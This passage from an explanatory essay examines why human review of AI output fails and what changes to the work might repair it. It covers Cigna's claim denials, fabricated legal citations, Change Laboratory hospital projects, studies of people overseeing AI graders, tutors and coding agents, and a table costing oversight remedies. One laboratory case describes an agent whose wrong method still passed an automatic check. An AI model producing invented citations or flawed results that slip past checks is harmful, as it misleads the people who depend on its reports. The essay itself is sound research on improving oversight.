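Review failed in different ways in the two cases. According to the former employees, Cigna assigned the review to particular doctors but designed a procedure that left them no time for it. The lawyers had enough time between them but had never agreed who would check. More time would address the first problem but do little for the second.

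The patients sued Cigna rather than its doctors, and the special master made the law firms pay, so neither case turned the person who signed into a moral crumple zone in the legal sense. Individuals were less protected from bad publicity, since ProPublica named medical directors and reported how many claims they had denied.

### What stays hidden

These cases became known because something went wrong and somebody noticed, so they show that review can fail in these ways but not how often it does. *Lacey* came to light only because the special master looked up a few of the citations. Even he initially missed one of the two non-existent cases, and the lawyers found it when he made them check everything. An invented case is fairly easy to expose because a search finds nothing, whereas someone has to read a real judgment to discover that a quotation from it is false. The known failures therefore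 probably overrepresent invented cases relative to false quotations.

For the same reason, a count of court rulings on invented citations can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It leaves out the errors that nobody noticed and the briefs in which a lawyer caught the AI's mistakes before filing. The special master wrote in 2025 that courts were dealing with improper uses of AI "with greater frequency". That could mean lawyers had become less careful, more of them were using AI, or judges had become more suspicious.

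Appeals against insurers' decisions have a similar limitation. According to ProPublica, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna after the PxDx investigation about a different kind of decision, refusals to approve treatment in advance, where about 80% of appeals succeeded. If the same share applied to PxDx and 5% of the 300,000 denials were appealed, reviewers would overturn 12,000 denials and uphold 3,000, and nobody would re-examine the other 285,000. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anything from 4% to 99%.

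## Attempts to repair review by changing the work

Changing the work is a stronger test of activity theory than explaining a failure afterwards. If conflicts in the work cause rubber-stamping and workarounds, removing a conflict should help reviewers catch more errors, while training or a clearer screen should do little if the conflict remains. An ideal study would take similar departments using the same AI tool, give some more reading time, some a training course and some nothing, and plant errors in the AI output that each department reviews. Nobody seems to have published such a study. The nearest evidence comes from hospital reorganisations that did not involve AI and from small studies of people who oversee AI.

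### The Change Laboratory

Engeström's group developed the Change Laboratory in the 1990s to guide workplaces through expansive learning. *Using Activity Theory to transform medical work and learning* (Engeström and Pyörälä, 2020) describes the usual steps. Researchers first collect interviews, observations and video from the workplace and select extracts that show disturbances, which they call the "mirror". In a radiology department, the mirror might show a radiologist working around the override form.

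The staff meet for six to ten sessions. They watch the extracts and question how they work now. Then they discuss what causes the problems and how the arrangement came about, while someone writes the causes and suggestions on a whiteboard. The radiologists might realise that the hospital introduced the form when the tool raised three false alarms a day, and that the tool now raises 30. Next, the staff draft a new model of the work, look for weaknesses in it and try it out. They might replace the form with a single button and ask the supplier to examine a sample of overrides every week. Finally, they assess the process, although consolidating the results typically continues after the sessions.

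Video could be especially useful for AI review, because a reviewer whose checking has become automatic may not know that she has stopped checking. But she would have to let researchers film her skipping a required step, and a content moderator on a one-year contract might reasonably refuse.

### Helsinki's children's hospital and later medical cases

The best-known intervention of this kind concerned children in Helsinki with long-term illnesses such as asthma and severe allergies. Many went back and forth between hospitals and local health centres without anyone taking overall responsibility. One three-year-old, Simon, made 29 visits to four providers in 1997. The Children's Hospital, under pressure to cut costs, asked Engeström and his team for help. About 60 doctors, nurses, managers and other staff met for ten three-hour sessions, ending in February 1998, which comes to about 1,800 working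 hours if everyone attended throughout.

Hospital staff sat on one side of the room and health centre staff on the other. Parents spoke on video, and some came in person. The first case was a boy whose hospital treatment had begun in August. By mid-November, his health centre doctor had received no information about it. The hospital staff said the health centre must have lost the papers, and the health centre staff replied that the hospital often failed to send them. No one began to describe the problem as one that both sides shared until the third session.

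The hospital's head physician had arrived with a solution, the "critical pathway", which sets out the steps for treating a particular disease. In the seventh session, he asked the doctor designing the allergy pathway how it would help a child with several illnesses. She began by describing one plan for asthma and another for food allergy. Engeström calls her answer something of a turning point for the head physician. Pathways organised the treatment of each disease inside the hospital, but the children's problems arose in coordinating care across diseases and institutions. A department that buys a better display for its AI tool could make a similar mistake if the problem is in how the department and the supplier work together.

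The project led to a new tool, the care agreement, which a later Helsinki project developed for adults with several chronic illnesses. In the later project, staff and patients examined ten cases in nine sessions. The agreement listed a patient's diagnoses and main concerns, each provider's plan, and how they would keep one another informed. Everyone involved signed it, including the patient. *Making theory explicit* describes a pilot in which ten doctors and nurses each tried the agreement, a care map and a calendar with one patient. Old habits persisted, and in one negotiation the chief physician had to remind her colleagues to let the patient sign.

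These projects show that staff can identify a conflict between organisations and design something to deal with it. They are much weaker evidence that patients did better as a result, because the researchers relied mainly on recordings, interviews and documents that staff produced, and had no control group. Any improvement in the work may also have come from 60 people discussing a problem for 30 hours, rather than from the organisers' theory.

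*Unraveling the helix of change* (Kajamaa, 2011) followed change efforts in four Finnish public healthcare organisations between 2004 and 2010. One site was a surgical unit that was short of resources but whose managers wanted more operations, a position like that of the reviewer with 160 cases. Kajamaa found that continuous efforts could bring significant improvements, but some projects stopped or never spread beyond the ward where they began, and deeper change could take years. The thesis was not an independent evaluation, since Kajamaa had worked on the surgical unit project and Engeström was her supervisor, but it did report failures.

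Researchers have since used the method in Brazil, Britain and Denmark. Skipper, Musaeus and Nøhr worked with doctors in a Danish children's outpatient clinic to combine patient care with the training of junior colleagues (*The paediatric change laboratory*, 2016). *Group Membership and Social Identities in a Formative Intervention* covers a project in a Mexican hospital. No published Change Laboratory, including these, seems to have dealt with the review of AI output.

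Testing one would also be awkward because researchers couldn't say beforehand which change they were testing. In *Expansive Visibilization of Work* (1999), Engeström concludes from the children's hospital that managers can't neatly control such a process from above, and that clear goals may emerge only after people have put a solution into practice. Researchers could still decide in advance to measure the catch rate, and compare departments that held the sessions with departments that spent the same hours on ordinary training.

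### Graders who were asked to oversee

Work design theory, a branch of organisational psychology, also looks to the job itself for the causes of poor performance. It studies how the content and organisation of tasks affect people's motivation and wellbeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that describes good work as stimulating, possible to master, autonomous, connected to other people and tolerable in its demands.

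In one study, 12 people with grading experience, in four groups of three, oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout looked so much like an exam that "I reverted to old habits of grading".

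The participants then looked for a subset worth checking. Some chose answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to be less reliable, and others looked for students who might fail because of an AI mistake. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. When they designed interfaces on paper, two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to grade everything again. Checking only a subset makes the job more manageable, but it conflicts with any rule that requires a person to consider every decision.

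### Eight tutors and a new interface

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tried out such ideas in a real job. For three months they followed eight tutors on a statistics course at a German university. The course's 159 students used an AI learning assistant, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week, alongside teaching and grading. The tutors wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended the weekly staff meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

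In the first workshop, tutors described the reviewing as boring and repetitive, and most did not know whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week nine, the researchers added five interface features and made one change to the assistant.

| Change | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors choose conversations by length and other criteria | Seven tutors valued the control, but the task still felt repetitive |
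| Peer sharing | Tutors post conversations for colleagues to discuss | It created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Tutors receive comments on their own feedback | Tutors valued it, and one wanted it more often and in real time |
| Save for later | Tutors set a conversation aside | One used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Tutors write to the student concerned | Students couldn't reply, and one tutor used it to report errors to the AI |
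| New instructions for the assistant | The researchers build the tutors' comments into the assistant's behaviour | Tutors saw more point in reviewing but still doubted that their comments mattered |

After the changes, all but one of the tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers understanding the job and doing it well. Ratings of how connected the task was to other people stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though the tutors liked peer sharing. The researchers suggest that peer sharing may have made them notice the lack of connection.

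The interface couldn't solve two problems. The tutors' comments changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. This was sensible, but it meant asking tutors to take care over comments that usually had no effect. The tutors also didn't know how the assistant was supposed to behave. One noticed having objected to something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to set the standard.

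This partly supports activity theory's prediction about new interfaces. The features improved parts of the job, but the tutors complained mainly about the link between their reviewing and the people who controlled the assistant. An economist would also expect people to lose interest in comments that have no effect.

The study is weak evidence about the quality of review. Its eight participants used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of a busy term, and there was no comparison group. The study also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found. A tutor who uses the filter to choose more interesting conversations may enjoy the work more and still miss the errors in the dull ones.

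### Checking before, during and after

AI agents carry out many steps on their own, so a reviewer can intervene before the final output. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who used software agents at work. The developers set limits in advance, for example by listing files that an agent must not delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and divided large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and most of the checking they described came afterwards.

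Some participants read every line of the agent's code for important systems, but many used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, relied on passing tests, skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that the lines "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because agents produce more output than anyone can examine, but the study didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in summer 2025, when participants gave agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would make it harder both to watch the agent and to check its work afterwards.

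In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) divide oversight into auditing afterwards, monitoring live and steering in advance. They draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi also worked on the study of developers, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked. Such an audit can take a long time. In another example, five agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words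 to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

Live monitoring leaves more time to prevent harm, but the person has to keep up with the agent. A simple graph helped in the laboratory, because a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate, and a biologist can see at once if they don't. Steering prevents some errors, but the more detail a scientist puts into the instructions, the more of the work she has already done herself.

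Passi and Singh conclude that organisations shouldn't leave oversight to individual users. They advise deployers to obtain access to logs and a right to independent review before adopting an agent, and to define in advance what counts as an incident. Reviewers should have dedicated time and training, and the organisation should specify who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or contest an output. Activity theorists would recommend much the same, but the fieldwork did not test whether organisations that follow this advice catch more errors.

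### What six measures would cost

The example of the reviewer with 800 cases a week gives a rough estimate of what several remedies would achieve. As before, 32 outputs are wrong, and a full reading takes six minutes and catches 90% of errors. Suppose software can identify the riskiest tenth of the cases, and that these contain 20 of the errors, the same proportion as in the earlier moderation example.

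| Arrangement | Working hours a week | Errors stopped (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads 360 cases and approves the rest | 40 | 13 |
| Two reviewers divide the cases and read them all | 80 | 29 |
| Two people independently read every case | 160 | Almost 32, if they miss different errors |
| One reviewer reads only the 80 riskiest cases | 8 | 18 |
| Nobody checks | 0 | 0 |

**Protected reading time** is the obvious remedy when the quota makes proper review impossible. In the example, it doubles the cost and more than doubles the number of errors stopped. But the physicians in the heart-sound experiment and the lawyers in *Lacey* had enough time and still missed errors. Before hiring anyone, a department could give some reviewers more time for a month and compare their catch rates with those of the other reviewers. Protected time would probably create a new conflict with the budget,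 because when the AI makes few mistakes, reading time looks like spare time and managers will be tempted to fill it with other work.

**Planting known errors** is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. Anthropic used it to test how people approve commands. A department that planted 50 errors and measured a 90% catch rate could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 80% and 97%. Reading them would take five hours, and someone would have to prepare them and make sure none took effect. Planting all 50 in one week would raise the share of wrong outputs from 4% to almost 10%, which might make reviewers more alert than usual, so spreading them over several months would be better. The method also requires an agreed right answer, which the statistics tutors didn't have. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will have a reason to look for signs of a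 planted case instead of reading properly.

**A second independent reader** needs many hours to stop each extra error if the first one already reads properly. In the example, the second reader spends another 80 hours and stops about three more errors, or one every 28 hours. The first full reading stops one in less than three hours. The gain is smaller still if both readers find the same cases difficult. Two readers may also reject more good outputs, and someone has to settle their disagreements. Each may relax because the other will check, as the lawyers did. A second reading therefore makes most sense where a single missed error would be very serious, and the second reader shouldn't see the first one's answer.

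**Reviewing fewer but riskier cases** gives the best return in the table. It stops more errors than the overloaded reviewer does, in a fifth of the time. The graders in the workshops had the same idea, and the experiments by Agarwal and his co-authors also supported dividing cases between people and AI. But 12 errors never reach a person, and the result depends on how well the software flags its own doubtful cases. Reading a random 100 of the other 720 cases would take ten hours and find fewer than two errors on average, so it would mainly be useful for checking over time whether the selection still works. Selective review also conflicts with the ICO's draft guidance, which rules out spot checks.

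**Protecting people who reject an output** would help where managers or rules discourage overrides, as in Poland's job centres and Virginia's pretrial offices. An employer could remove limits on overrides and examine a sample of acceptances as closely as rejections. Asking for a written reason for every acceptance would be fairer still, but at one minute each, the reasons would take more than 13 hours a week to write. If protection made rejection the safe choice, reviewers might reject too much. If they rejected 2% of good outputs instead of 1%, they would make nearly eight more wrongful rejections a week. No study described here has measured whether protection raises the share of bad outputs that reviewers catch, although both economists and activity theorists would expect it to.

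**Removing a check that adds nothing** saves money and stops the organisation from promising a review that doesn't happen. It can also reduce mistakes, as it would with the inattentive reviewer in the first example. But the organisation should first measure the catch rate and find out what else the reviewer does. A moderator who changes few outputs may still notice a new kind of abuse, and a nurse who changes few may still explain an alert to a doctor. Once the check is gone, someone else has to answer for the decisions and hear complaints, which could use up part of the saving. Where the law requires human review, an organisation that can't make the check work may have to stop using AI for those decisions.
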